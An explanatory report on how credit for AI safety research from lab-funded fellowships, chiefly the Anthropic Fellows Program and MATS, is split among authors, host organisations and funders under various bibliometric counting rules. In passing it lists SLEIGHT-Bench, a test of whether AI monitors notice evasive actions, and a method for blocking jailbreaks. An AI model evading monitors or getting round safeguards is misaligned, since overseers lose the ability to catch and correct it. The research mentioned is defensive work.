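# Lab-funded fellowships and grants, and who gets credit for the AI safety research they produce

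## How a research paper is credited to authors, employers and funders

AI companies support safety research by people outside their staff through fellowships, grants, mentoring and free use of their models or processors. The resulting papers may carry the name of the company, a university, a nonprofit, or all three. For example, a company might pay a researcher a stipend for six months, while two of its employees suggest a project and discuss it with her every week. She runs the experiments and writes most of the paper in a nonprofit's office, and never joins the company's staff. It is unclear how credit for that paper should be divided among her, the company and the nonprofit.

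AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, through accident or misuse. Some researchers study the internal workings of models to find out how they reach their answers, some test models for dangerous abilities, and some look for ways to train them to behave as their developers intend. Studies define the field differently. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers only technical work on building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale accident or misuse risks. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) also includes policy research and the harms that appear once a product is in use.

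People count these papers by organisation to learn who does the work, who pays for it, and how much of it comes from researchers independent of the companies that build the systems. Delaney and colleagues had funders in mind, because a foundation that ignores what the companies are likely to study may pay to duplicate their work. Strauss and colleagues worried that the companies best placed to notice harms from their products also have economic and reputational reasons to downplay them. The most relevant companies are the frontier labs, which train the most capable models, chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researcher with the stipend is hard to classify in such a count because she did most of the work as an outsider, but a frontier lab paid for it, so her independence is debatable.

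### Where a paper records credit

She is a fellow, a researcher on a fixed-term stipend who is not employed by the company that funds or mentors the work. Her two advisers are mentors, established researchers who propose or supervise a fellow's project and often work at a lab. The nonprofit is the host organisation, the body that runs a programme or houses its fellows.

A paper can credit its authors, their employers and its funders in four places: the author list, the affiliations (the institutions that authors name on the first page), the acknowledgement (the note thanking funders, programmes and helpers who are not authors) and the funding statement, which authors often fold into the acknowledgement. For example, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studies a direction in language models' internal activity that tracks how closely a model is keeping to its usual assistant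 character. The first of its five authors, Christina Lu, lists three affiliations: MATS (a research mentoring programme), the Anthropic Fellows Program and the University of Oxford. Another author lists MATS alone, and the other three list Anthropic. In the acknowledgement, the authors state that they did the research under the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes. They thank one person for early mentorship and another for managing the computing, but do not say who paid for what.

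Publishers and universities differ on what an affiliation means. The University of Edinburgh (2025) tells its researchers to name the place where they did the research, whatever their current institution. It quotes the journal group Nature Portfolio, which says the primary affiliation should be the institution where an author did most of the work. Under these rules, a fellow who worked in a nonprofit's office would list the nonprofit. Cambridge University Press' *Author affiliations* is broader and says an affiliation may stand for an institution that conducted, supported or approved the research. A company that pays a stipend has surely supported the research, so the fellow could list the company as well. Cambridge would then treat the company as accountable for the research alongside the authors, as it does the other institutions on the first page.

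Institutions also have an interest in which affiliations authors list. *Claiming institutional affiliations*, a discussion from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), notes that universities depend on rankings for recruitment and income, and that they can raise their measured output by pressing authors to add an affiliation. It also notes that early-career researchers may properly have several affiliations or no permanent one. Fellows are often in this position, so they have more choice than most authors about which affiliations to list.

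Funding statements are a better guide to who funded a paper, though an imperfect one. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) requires each accepted paper to list third-party support for the work over the previous 36 months, including support for personnel, computing hardware and cloud services. Its model statement includes a company scholarship and donated processors. A fellow's stipend clearly belongs on such a list, and so do compute credits, which give free or discounted use of a company's models or processors. The mentors' salaries probably do not, since an employer is not really a third party to its own employee's paper. Authors add the statement only to the final version, so a draft they post online before review may lack it.

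### Who may be an author

The best-known authorship rules come from medicine. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, written by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, sets out four conditions, and an author must meet all of them:

- a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data;
- drafting the paper, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
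- approving the final version;
- agreeing to be accountable for the work.

Under these rules, people who only raised the money or provided general supervision of a research group should be acknowledged, not listed as authors. A mentor who suggested the question, helped design the experiments and revised the draft can meet all four conditions, but one who only looked in once a month and approved the computing budget cannot. Much ordinary mentoring falls between these two cases, and ICMJE leaves the decision to the authors themselves. It also protects mentors by saying that nobody who made a substantial contribution should lose authorship because colleagues never offered them a chance to work on the draft.

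ACM (2023), the main professional society for computer scientists, requires each author to make a substantial intellectual contribution, help draft or revise the paper, and take full responsibility for its content. ACM, ICMJE and NeurIPS all bar AI systems from the author list. So if a lab's model wrote most of a fellow's code, the lab gets no credit for it in any count based on authors' names.

To describe contributions in more detail, many publishers use CRediT, a standard vocabulary of 14 contributor roles maintained by the American standards body NISO. NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* include three that closely fit lab-supported work. "Supervision" covers oversight and leadership of the research, including "mentorship external to the core team". "Resources" covers providing computing, among other things. "Funding acquisition" means obtaining the project's financial support, so it describes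 the person who won the grant, not the company that gave it. NISO says the roles are not designed to determine authorship.

The ICMJE criteria can determine whether a mentor is listed as an author or in the acknowledgements, and CRediT can record what the mentor did. Neither specifies how to convert individual contributions into an organisation's share of a paper, which requires a counting rule.

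### Five ways to count one paper

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, has many such rules. Gauffriau (2020), in *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970–2018*, identified 32. She also cites an earlier check of 99 bibliometric studies, which found that the choice of rule could affect the results of two thirds of them. Many studies, she notes, do not justify their choice. Five rules are enough to cover the safety papers discussed here.

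An invented paper with four authors can serve as an example. The first author is a fellow who lists the host organisation as her affiliation. The second works at a university, which pays her salary. The third and fourth are mentors employed by a frontier lab, which also pays the fellow's stipend and the computing bill. One of the mentors proposed the research question.

An any-affiliation count, which bibliometricians call full counting, gives an organisation one full paper whenever one of its people is an author. If the lab, the host and the university each have an author on a paper, it is counted three times. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) records the usual complaint that the totals for all participants add up to more than the number of papers in existence. This doesn't matter when counting how many papers a lab contributed to, but it is a serious problem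 when measuring how much of the field's work the lab did.

A first-author count gives the whole paper to the first author's organisation, so the host scores 1 and the lab scores 0. The reasoning, as Waltman and van Eck (2015) explain in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, is that the first author is often the most important contributor, except in fields that list authors alphabetically. The rule suits a fellow's paper in that it follows the person who usually did most of the work, but it ignores everyone else.

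A lead-organisation count also credits the paper to a single organisation, the one that somebody judges to have led it. That judgement depends on what leading means. The lab led if leading means setting the question and supervising the work, but the host, or at least its fellow, led if it means running the experiments. Waltman and van Eck describe a more mechanical count, which credits the corresponding author, the person who handles letters about the paper. But that job is partly clerical, and the count can end in a tie, because some papers list more than one address for correspondence. Lu and colleagues give one at Oxford and one at Anthropic.

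A fractional count divides credit for the paper equally among its authors. Each of the four carries a quarter, so the lab scores 0.5 and the host and the university 0.25 each. Waltman and van Eck argue against giving each organisation an equal share, which here would be a third. Their example is a paper with nine authors from one organisation and one from another, where an equal split would give the lone author's employer an implausible half of the credit. Like them, people who rank institutions commonly prefer fractional to full counting. *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (2012), which compares 500 universities, prefers it because full counting counts joint papers several times.

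The fractions are harder to calculate when a fellow has several affiliations. Waltman and van Eck divide such an author's part equally among the institutions listed. By that method, Lu's fifth of *The Assistant Axis* splits into three fifteenths. Anthropic gets three fifths (0.60) for its employees, or 0.67 in total if its Fellows Program counts as part of the company. Strauss and colleagues assign each author to only one institution, giving priority to institutions in their study. Under that rule, if the Fellows Program counted as Anthropic, the company's part of the same paper would rise to 0.80.

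A funder count credits the paper, or a share of it, to whoever paid for it. If each author's share goes to whoever pays that author, the lab gets three quarters of the invented paper, for the fellow and both mentors, the university gets the rest, and the host gets nothing. In practice, outsiders can't see the payroll, so they rely on what authors disclose. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) traced funders through the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences and found industry funding behind roughly 10 percent of papers from 2018 to 2022. That figure is lower than those from affiliation counts, and the paper treats its funding data as a lower bound. Part of the gap probably arises because employees seldom acknowledge their wages as funding. For the invented paper, a count based on acknowledgements would include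 the fellow's stipend but might miss both mentors' wages.

The table shows the scores, assuming the judge in the lead-organisation count chooses the lab. The last column shows the lab's score if the fellow lists the lab's fellowship programme as her affiliation instead of the host and if the counter treats that programme as part of the lab.

| Rule | Lab | Host | University | Lab, if the fellow lists its programme |
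|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-affiliation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First-author | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lead-organisation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fractional | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Funder, by authors' pay | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The lab's credit ranges from none of the paper to all of it. Changing only the fellow's listed affiliation from the host to the lab raises the lab's score from 0 to 1 in the first-author count and from 0.5 to 0.75 in the fractional one. Authorship matters just as much. If the mentors had done too little to qualify as authors under ICMJE's rules and appeared only in the acknowledgement, and the fellow still listed the host, the lab would score zero in the any-affiliation, first-author and fractional counts. It would get credit only in the funder count, where it would score 0.5 because the fellow would be one of the two remaining authors.

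### From papers to concentration

Concentration is how much of a field's output comes from a few organisations. To measure it, one first divides each organisation's credit by the total to get its share. With fractional counts, the total is the number of papers. With any-affiliation counts, each organisation on a paper gets a full credit, so the total can exceed the number of papers. If a lab is one of three organisations on a field's only paper, it took part in 100 percent of the papers but holds 33 percent of the credits. Both figures are correct, so a reader needs to know which one a study is reporting.

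The top-three share is the combined share of the three organisations with the most credit. It is easy to grasp, though a change of counting rule may also change which three organisations are in it, and it is blind to how they divide the credit among themselves. The Herfindahl index fills that gap. It is the sum of the squared shares of all organisations:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where sᵢ is the share of organisation i and n is the number of organisations. Squaring makes large shares weigh more than small ones. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page, written for American merger control, uses four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which gives 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.26. Their top-three share is 80 percent. A field with one organisation at 60 percent and four at 10 percent has the same top-three share, but its index is 0.40.

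Regulators usually square shares expressed as percentages, so a score of 0.26 becomes 2,600. ProMarket (2024), a competition policy publication, also describes the version that uses shares between zero and one, in which a complete monopoly scores one. The Department of Justice calls a market highly concentrated above 1,800 points, or 0.18. That threshold is for judging mergers, and there is no particular reason it should mark a danger point for research.

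The index depends on how the counting rule treats a fellow's paper. If the invented paper were the entire field, its fractional shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 would give an index of 0.375. If the fellow listed the lab's programme as her affiliation instead of the host, the shares would be 0.75 and 0.25, and the index would be 0.625.

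## The Anthropic Fellows Program

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people from outside Anthropic to spend four months on a research project that the company's staff supervise. Anthropic reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025 and that most have published something. Their papers raise the same problem of credit as the invented paper above, and including or excluding them could change Anthropic's total a good deal.

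### From a pilot to five tracks

Anthropic announced the programme in December 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows. They would work full-time for six months, starting in March 2025, on subjects such as defending models against misuse and testing them for dangerous abilities. The company mainly wanted to help mid-career technical people move into safety research, and it hoped each fellow would finish a paper as first or joint first author. Over the previous year, Anthropic staff had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, some through MATS.

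The length of the fellowship then changed twice. In August 2025 Anthropic advertised an "external collaboration program" of about two months, with a possible extension of four more depending on progress and performance. By January 2026 the term was four months, again with a possible extension, and it was still four months in November.

The range of subjects also grew. In January 2026 Anthropic was also recruiting for a separate security track, and in the spring it opened the programme to other teams. In a June advertisement, it listed five tracks: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs), and economics and societal impacts. USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school in Los Angeles, told its students about five similar tracks for January 2027, the last now called The Anthropic Institute.

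Some of this work is not safety research by most definitions. Fellows on the reinforcement learning track may build training environments for safety-related tasks, or ones that make Anthropic's model, Claude, more capable in the fellows' own fields of expertise. Anthropic calls some fellows' projects "capabilities-focused", and Delaney and colleagues' definition of safety research would exclude such projects.

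It is unclear whether the 200 fellows include people on these tracks. Anthropic gives the figure in an announcement about AI safety research, which suggests that it covers only safety, but its job advertisements use the name "Anthropic Fellows Program" for all five tracks. The figure may therefore overstate the number of safety fellows, though probably not by much so far, because fellows on the other three tracks are very unlikely to have started before the summer. In March 2026, Anthropic still mentioned only safety and security fellows in its advertisement for the safety track, and the June advertisement was for cohorts starting in July or later.

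Two newer schemes could add to the confusion. In October 2026 Anthropic advertised for philosophers, lawyers and other experts to evaluate and improve Claude's reasoning in their fields. The advertisement, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, offers $100,000 to $167,000 for four months and access to internal tools. In November Anthropic opened applications for a Residency for professors, founders and senior engineers, which pays an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000. Both differ a lot from the original fellowship in pay and access, but an acknowledgement of a fellowship from "Anthropic" may not show which one the author held. OpenAI runs a similar fellowship.

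### How a project comes about

Anthropic's staff usually propose the projects. In 2025 the company advertised for a programme lead who would collect proposals from its researchers, ask for feedback on them, coordinate the selection of the best, and match fellows to projects by skill and interest. Anthropic now describes a process in which fellows have more say. Mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose a project and shape it with the mentor. Both accounts may be accurate, because fellows can choose freely from a list that the company has already filtered. Either way, the research has to fit Anthropic's priorities.

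The company therefore has a stronger claim to the work than a funder that only pays for projects researchers devised themselves. But a fellow who picks a question from a list, works out how to answer it, runs the experiments and writes up the results has still made a substantial contribution by ICMJE's standard.

Constellation handles much of the administration. It describes itself as an independent research centre in Berkeley and also runs its own safety fellowship, Astra. For Anthropic, it manages applications and interviews, runs the Berkeley workspace and supports the fellows who work on safety and security. Anthropic directly supports those on capabilities-focused projects. Fellows can also use a workspace in London or work remotely from the United States, Britain or Canada.

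Constellation is therefore the host organisation for many safety fellows. Under the University of Edinburgh's rule, a fellow who worked in Berkeley could reasonably list Constellation. But the published terms give Constellation no part in choosing or supervising the research, so crediting a paper to it alone would misrepresent where the ideas came from.

The fellows are not Anthropic employees. The company said in its 2024 announcement that they would "not be officially employed by Anthropic", and in its 2026 advertisements it warns applicants that its policies for full-time roles do not apply to them. Otherwise, the fellowship looks much like a job. Fellows work 40 hours a week, receive a weekly stipend and some benefits, and have a supervisor at the company.

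Unlike employees, fellows are expected to work mainly with outside infrastructure, such as open-source models and public APIs (interfaces through which anyone can pay to use a company's model). Most of them should therefore not need the access to unreleased models and internal code that an employee might have. An independent researcher with the same money and equally good advice could probably have done much of the same work. This is a good reason to treat the fellows as outsiders, though it is little evidence of who chose their research questions.

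### What a fellowship costs

Anthropic publishes enough of its terms to allow a rough estimate of the cost. In its January 2026 advertisement for safety fellows, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. The University of Chicago listed the same amounts for its graduate students in the middle of the year. Four months is a little over 17 weeks, so the sums are:

- stipend: 17 × $3,850 = $65,450
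- computing: 4 × $15,000 = $60,000
- total: $125,450

The stipend figure matches the one in Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, a little more than $65,000. A total of roughly $125,000 assumes the fellow is paid in US dollars, stays exactly four months and spends the whole computing budget. An extension to six months would raise the total to about $190,000.

The estimate leaves out benefits, office space, whatever Anthropic pays Constellation, and the mentors' time. The mentors' time could be a large cost, since senior researchers at frontier labs are expensive and some projects have two or more mentors. On the other hand, the computing may cost Anthropic less than its face value, because any of the budget a fellow spends on Claude through the public API returns to the company as revenue.

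At these rates, 200 fellowships would cost about $25 million. This is only a rough estimate of what Anthropic has spent, because the earlier cohorts had different terms. A paper by two fellows would cost around $250,000, excluding the cost of any Anthropic staff who worked on it. A count based on authors' affiliations could easily miss all of this money.

### Publications and jobs

Anthropic has reported the programme's results several times, with slightly different wording each time. The differences matter when comparing the percentages.

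| Date | Publications | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Over 80% "produced papers" in "previous cohorts" | Over 40% "received a full-time offer" |
| June 2026 | Over 80% "produced papers" in "one of our earlier cohorts" | 25–50% "received a full-time offer" |
| November 2026 | Over 65% "have published work from their fellowship" | Over 35% from past cohorts "subsequently joined" |

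The 80 percent figure probably describes the first cohort, which started in March 2025. Applications for the next cohort closed in August, and fellows who received an extension would still have been working in January 2026. The change from "previous cohorts" to "one of our earlier cohorts" also suggests that not all later cohorts reached 80 percent.

The fall to 65 percent does not necessarily mean that fellows have become less productive. The later figure seems to cover everyone who has taken part, including some who had not finished by November or had finished too recently to publish. The two figures may also count different things, since a paper a fellow "produced" may be unpublished, while "published work" could include software or a blog post. If the 65 percent applies to all 200 fellows, about 130 people have published something. The number of papers is probably smaller, because fellows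 often work together.

January's job figure counts fellows who received offers from Anthropic, including any who declined, while November's counts only those who joined. The share who joined could therefore have stayed the same, or even risen, while the reported number fell from 40 to 35 percent. The range of 25 to 50 percent presumably reflects differences between cohorts. The number of recruits is not simply 35 percent of 200, because the percentage covers only past cohorts. If three quarters of the 200 had finished, a little over 50 would have joined.

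Recruitment is plainly one of the programme's purposes. Anthropic tells applicants that a good candidate "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic", though it does not promise anyone a job. Most fellows do not join the company, and Anthropic says it has helped many of them find safety work elsewhere. One could see the fellowship as a long, well-paid job trial whose papers are the company's own research, but that view fits the fellows who join better than those who don't.

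Hiring also affects the affiliations on papers. A paper often appears months after the research is finished, and by then an author may have moved from the fellowship to Anthropic's staff. Under Edinburgh's rule, she would list the place where she did the work, but she may well prefer to list her new employer, or both. If she lists only Anthropic, the company gets her whole share of the paper in a fractional count, even though she did the research as an outsider.

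### Who gets credit for the circuit-tracing tools

One of the programme's better-known products is a software library for studying how language models reach their answers. Anthropic researchers developed the underlying method and published it in March 2025, in a paper with 27 authors and a single affiliation, Anthropic (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Two months later the company released the library, which lets anyone apply the method to models whose parameters are public. Two fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote it, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. The four described it that November in a workshop paper, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025).

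The method starts with a transcoder, a separate neural network that imitates part of a language model but has only a few "features" active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as Texas or the Spanish language. The software calculates how strongly each active feature affects later features and the model's next word, then draws the results as a network called an attribution graph. Users can remove the weaker connections, label the remaining features, and test their interpretation by turning features up or down.

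In one demonstration, the authors gave Gemma-2, a small model from Google, the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. When the authors suppressed the Texas features and strengthened California ones, the model's most likely answer changed to Sacramento, and the probability of Austin fell from 44 to 9 percent. This suggests that the model identified the state before naming its capital.

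Anthropic's researchers had already seen the same pattern in other models. The fellows and their mentors added an efficient public version of the method and transcoders they trained for several open models. Their version worked on models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source work on such circuits had stopped at 2 billion.

Of the paper's four authors, Hanna lists the University of Amsterdam as his affiliation, and Piotrowski, Lindsey and Ameisen list Anthropic. According to a footnote, Hanna and Piotrowski contributed equally and did their work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, yet they named different institutions. Piotrowski may have listed Anthropic because it ran his fellowship, or because he had joined the company by the time the paper came out.

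The table shows the result under each counting rule. The last two columns give Anthropic's score if both fellows had named the same organisation. The lead-organisation count assumes a judge who chooses Anthropic because its staff invented the method and supervised the project. The funder count assumes that the fellowship was both fellows' only source of pay during the work.

| Rule | Anthropic | University of Amsterdam | Anthropic, if both fellows listed Constellation | Anthropic, if both fellows listed Anthropic |
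|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-affiliation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First-author | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lead-organisation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Funder, by authors' pay | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first-author count is the hardest to defend here. It credits the whole paper to Amsterdam because Hanna's name precedes Piotrowski's, even though they contributed equally, according to the footnote. Splitting the credit between the joint first authors would give each institution half. That describes the fellows' affiliations better, but it still leaves out the mentors and the origin of the method.

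The lead-organisation count depends on whether fellowship participants count as part of Anthropic, which could reasonably be decided either way. Anthropic says in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that participants in its fellowship led the project. If they don't count as part of Anthropic, the lead might go to Amsterdam, the university whose address is the only one given for correspondence. But nothing in the paper suggests that the university proposed, supervised or paid for the project.

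The evidence for the funder count is slightly weaker than its score of 1 implies. The authors thank the Anthropic Fellows Program for "enabling and supporting this project" and name no other source of money. But Hanna was also affiliated with the University of Amsterdam, and if it was still paying him, it should get part of the credit. A count based only on the acknowledgement would still credit Anthropic with the whole paper, if the counter recognised the programme as Anthropic's.

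Fractional counting gives the most sensible result of the five, with 0.75 for Anthropic and 0.25 for Amsterdam. Even so, a third of Anthropic's score depends on Piotrowski's choice of affiliation. If he had listed Constellation, where the programme has its Berkeley workspace, Anthropic would have scored 0.5, even though the people, work and funding would have been the same.

Some contributors get no credit under any of the rules. Decode Research built the version of the tool on its website Neuronpedia, which lets people trace circuits without writing code. Anthropic named it as a collaborator when it released the tools, but *circuit-tracer* mentions Decode Research's staff only in the acknowledgement. The paper's author list also doesn't reflect some of the work done by Anthropic's own staff. According to Neuronpedia's account of the release, Anthropic spent significant time helping other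 organisations to understand and implement the method, which led to a joint project with Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

### How Anthropic presents fellows' work

Anthropic gave the fellows fairly generous credit when it released the tools. In the announcement on its research site, the company writes throughout about what "we" are releasing, but it says near the top that fellows led the project. At the end, it names Hanna and Piotrowski as the developers, Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors, and Decode Research as the builder of the Neuronpedia version. These few sentences give more information about who did what than the affiliations on the paper do. Anthropic's job advertisements also list some past projects under the fellows' names, followed by their mentors' names.

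Its list of safety publications is less informative. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* is the outlet of the company's Alignment Science team, which studies how to control future AI systems. The index puts fellows' work among the staff's papers without any label. It includes four of the projects that Anthropic names elsewhere as products of the fellowship:

- *Subliminal Learning*, on how one model can pass traits to another through seemingly unrelated data;
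- Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to test other models for bad behaviour;
- SLEIGHT-Bench, a test of whether AI monitors notice evasive actions;
- *Model Spec Midtraining*, on teaching a model about its intended behaviour before the later stages of training.

Each entry in the index has a title and a sentence or two of description, often beginning with "we". Readers have to open the papers to learn which ones fellows wrote. Someone who compiled a list of Anthropic's safety research from the index without checking the authors would credit the company with all of it.

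Anthropic also uses the word "fellow" loosely. It says in its current announcement that a fellow developed a method for blocking new kinds of jailbreak (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) using only a few examples of each. This is almost certainly *Rapid Response*, which the blog dates to November 2024, a month before Anthropic announced the programme. The person it calls a fellow was presumably one of the earlier outside collaborators. Anthropic calls the method a key component of the safeguards it applied to more capable models, which also shows how much the company can gain from such work.

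In a 2025 job advertisement for someone to lead the programme, Anthropic said that its fellowship and similar programmes had recently "led to a majority of our research papers and new hires" in Alignment Science. This is a recruiting notice that gives no figures and covers only a few months and one team, and "similar programs" could mean several things. But Anthropic had little reason to understate what its own staff had produced, and the claim is consistent with the number of fellows' projects on the blog.

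If it is even roughly right, the counting rule matters a great deal for this team. Counting any affiliation would credit Anthropic with nearly all the papers, because at least one mentor is usually an author. Counting only first authors could remove most of them, since the programme began with the aim that every fellow would be first or joint first author. The number removed would depend on the affiliation each fellow chose to list.

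## MATS fellows supervised by company researchers

MATS is a nonprofit that pairs people who want to do AI safety research with established researchers, who supervise them for about three months. The mentors work at frontier labs, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR. A lab employee may propose and supervise a fellow's project, as in the Anthropic Fellows Program, but MATS pays the stipend and computing costs.

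The programme has run since late 2021 and became an independent charity in 2024. It was once called SERI MATS, then the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, and according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions* the initials now stand for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. Papers refer to it by different names, so anyone searching acknowledgements for the programme has to look for all three.

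### Size and terms

MATS grew quickly in 2026. The table compares the totals MATS reported at the start of the year with those it reported between August and December, including on its home page.

| | Early 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 446 | 631 |
| Publications | over 150 | over 215 |
| Citations | over 7,400 | over 17,000 |
| h-index | 37 | 59 |

An h-index of 59 means 59 publications have at least 59 citations each. Publications rose by roughly 43 percent, while citations more than doubled. Researchers keep citing older papers, which explains part of the gap, but MATS may also have added papers it had missed or changed how it counts.

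Fellows who start in January 2027 will work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. They receive $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in total, plus housing, travel and weekday meals. MATS also offers up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects and up to $8,000 on others. The weekly stipend is a little over 40 percent of Anthropic's $3,850, though Anthropic's published terms don't include free housing.

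After the 12 weeks, fellows can apply to continue for another 6 or 12 months on $7,680 a month. MATS accepts about 80 percent of those who apply, and early in 2026 it said about three quarters of all fellows continued. The extension is at least twice as long as the main programme, so much of the work on a typical paper probably happens during it.

In August MATS also announced a 6-to-24-month Residency for up to 30 experienced researchers a year. Their papers should be easier to credit, because residents will pursue their own agendas and do not need a lab mentor.

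### Who pays for MATS

Charitable foundations pay for nearly all of MATS. The cash gifts listed for 2025 on its *Financial Transparency* page add up to about $20.9 million. About $20 million of that, or 96 percent, came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly named Open Philanthropy, and Good Ventures, its main backer. The grantmaker's records match MATS's list where the two overlap. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* page reports two grants totalling $3,382,029, the exact sum of two payments that MATS lists for 2024.

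No AI company appears among the cash donors for 2024 or 2025. The labs gave credits and product access instead:

- Anthropic gave model credits worth about $35,000 in late 2024.
- Google gave an academic award for its Gemini models, worth about $100,000, in November 2025.
- OpenAI gave access to ChatGPT Pro and its coding tool Codex, worth about $120,000, in March 2026.

These gifts total $255,000 over three years, a little over 1 percent of the cash MATS received in 2025 alone. Thinking Machines, another AI company, gave research grants, but MATS lists no dollar value for them. MATS has not yet listed any cash gifts for 2026, so a lab could have started giving money this year without appearing on the list. The list also would not include money a lab paid directly to a fellow.

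The labs' main contribution is therefore their employees' time. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Over 12 weeks that is at least 12 hours of meetings, compared with 480 hours of work by the fellow. Many mentors surely give more, and an hour with someone who knows the field well can save a beginner weeks. Even so, the lab gets a good deal, because a mentor with three fellows gets 120 hours of research a week on questions that interest the mentor, and the lab pays for none of it.

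Foundations pay for this work, so one could call it a charitable subsidy to the labs' research. The foundations presumably want the research too, and other researchers can use much of it because fellows publish it.

Acknowledgements record these payments unevenly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety features of AI agents, states that MATS funded two of its nine authors through stipends. Someone counting papers by funder could therefore credit MATS with two ninths of the paper, but would still have to decide whether to trace the money further, to the foundations that fund MATS. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, say only that they did the work as part of MATS, so readers have to know how the programme works to infer who paid.

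### How MATS chooses mentors

Researchers ask for more fellows than MATS can supply. For the early 2025 cohort, 87 people applied to be mentors and requested 223 fellows in total, while MATS expected to accept 80. MATS said that to choose among the applicants, it listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30, and ended up with the 12 who were available. These advisers came from safety nonprofits, labs' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmaking organisations.

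The advisers rated the applicants out of ten, mostly in their own areas of expertise, and the median applicant had four reviews. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of 7 or higher. It also took some applicants between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research, partly because it suspected its advisers had biases. The advisers also recommended how many fellows each mentor should get. For returning mentors, MATS considered ratings from previous fellows and from its own research managers.

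MATS calls this a "chain of trust", in which it picks advisers, who pick mentors, who pick fellows, who often pick their projects. The process favoured evaluations, oversight and control over interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. Competition to be a mentor remained stiff in the following cohort, with 115 applicants. MATS's *Summer 2025* page lists 57 mentors who took part and 98 fellows.

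MATS took conflicts of interest into account but did not name the advisers. One reader objected that summary statistics about the advisers were uninformative, and that publishing their names would make somebody accountable for the choices. The objection seems right, at least for lab employees, because an outsider can't tell whether they rated their own lab's applicants or how much difference it made.

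This selection gives MATS a stronger claim to credit for its fellows' papers than Constellation has for papers by Anthropic's fellows. Like Constellation, MATS doesn't usually choose the research question. But it decides which researchers get fellows and how many, and its managers meet most fellows every week to help with their research strategy.

### The Anthropic stream

MATS divides its fellows into streams, each with one or more mentors and a common research agenda. MATS's *Anthropic* page lists 11 mentors who share one application and often supervise projects together. They include Jack Lindsey, one of the two mentors on the circuit-tracing library, and Ethan Perez, who leads a team working on controlling AI systems and making them resistant to attack.

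Anthropic runs a session at the start of the programme where mentors pitch projects and fellows may pitch their own. Fellows then have about a week to try projects before submitting their preferences, and they receive an assignment in the second week. The mentor who pitched a project becomes its main mentor. The mentors say they want "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly", which suggests they expect to supply most of the research questions themselves.

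Projects in Anthropic's own fellowship start in much the same way. Papers from the two programmes may have a similar division of labour, even though Anthropic funds one programme and a foundation funds the other.

Mentors from other labs can also contribute a good deal. In the stream led by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, two fellows did the research, engineering and writing for a study of which sentences in a model's reasoning matter most to its answer. *Thought Anchors* names Nanda as the main supervisor and credits Arthur Conmy, also of Google DeepMind, with proposing one method of measuring a sentence's importance. Conmy's idea counts as a contribution to the design under ICMJE's rules. The paper's acknowledgement mentions MATS but not Google DeepMind.

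### Who pays after the first 12 weeks

MATS tells applicants to the Anthropic stream that fellows "frequently receive funding and continued mentorship" afterwards, and that this usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. MATS does not say who provides the funding.

MATS now arranges the stipend, housing and computing for the official extension. Applicants need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. When that mentor works at a lab, they help decide whether MATS spends another $46,000 to $92,000 on a fellow's stipend. For the early 2025 cohort, MATS based acceptance largely on a mentor's endorsement and on "securing external funding". A paper from that period could easily have one funder for its first three months and another for the rest.

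Anthropic probably pays for some fellows to continue their research after MATS. Christina Lu, who listed both MATS and Anthropic's fellowship on *The Assistant Axis*, may have started the paper in one program and finished it in the other. This would be a natural route, since the same people mentor in both. Other fellows join the company. Sara Price, whom MATS lists as a summer 2024 fellow, now leads alignment training at Anthropic and is a mentor in the stream.

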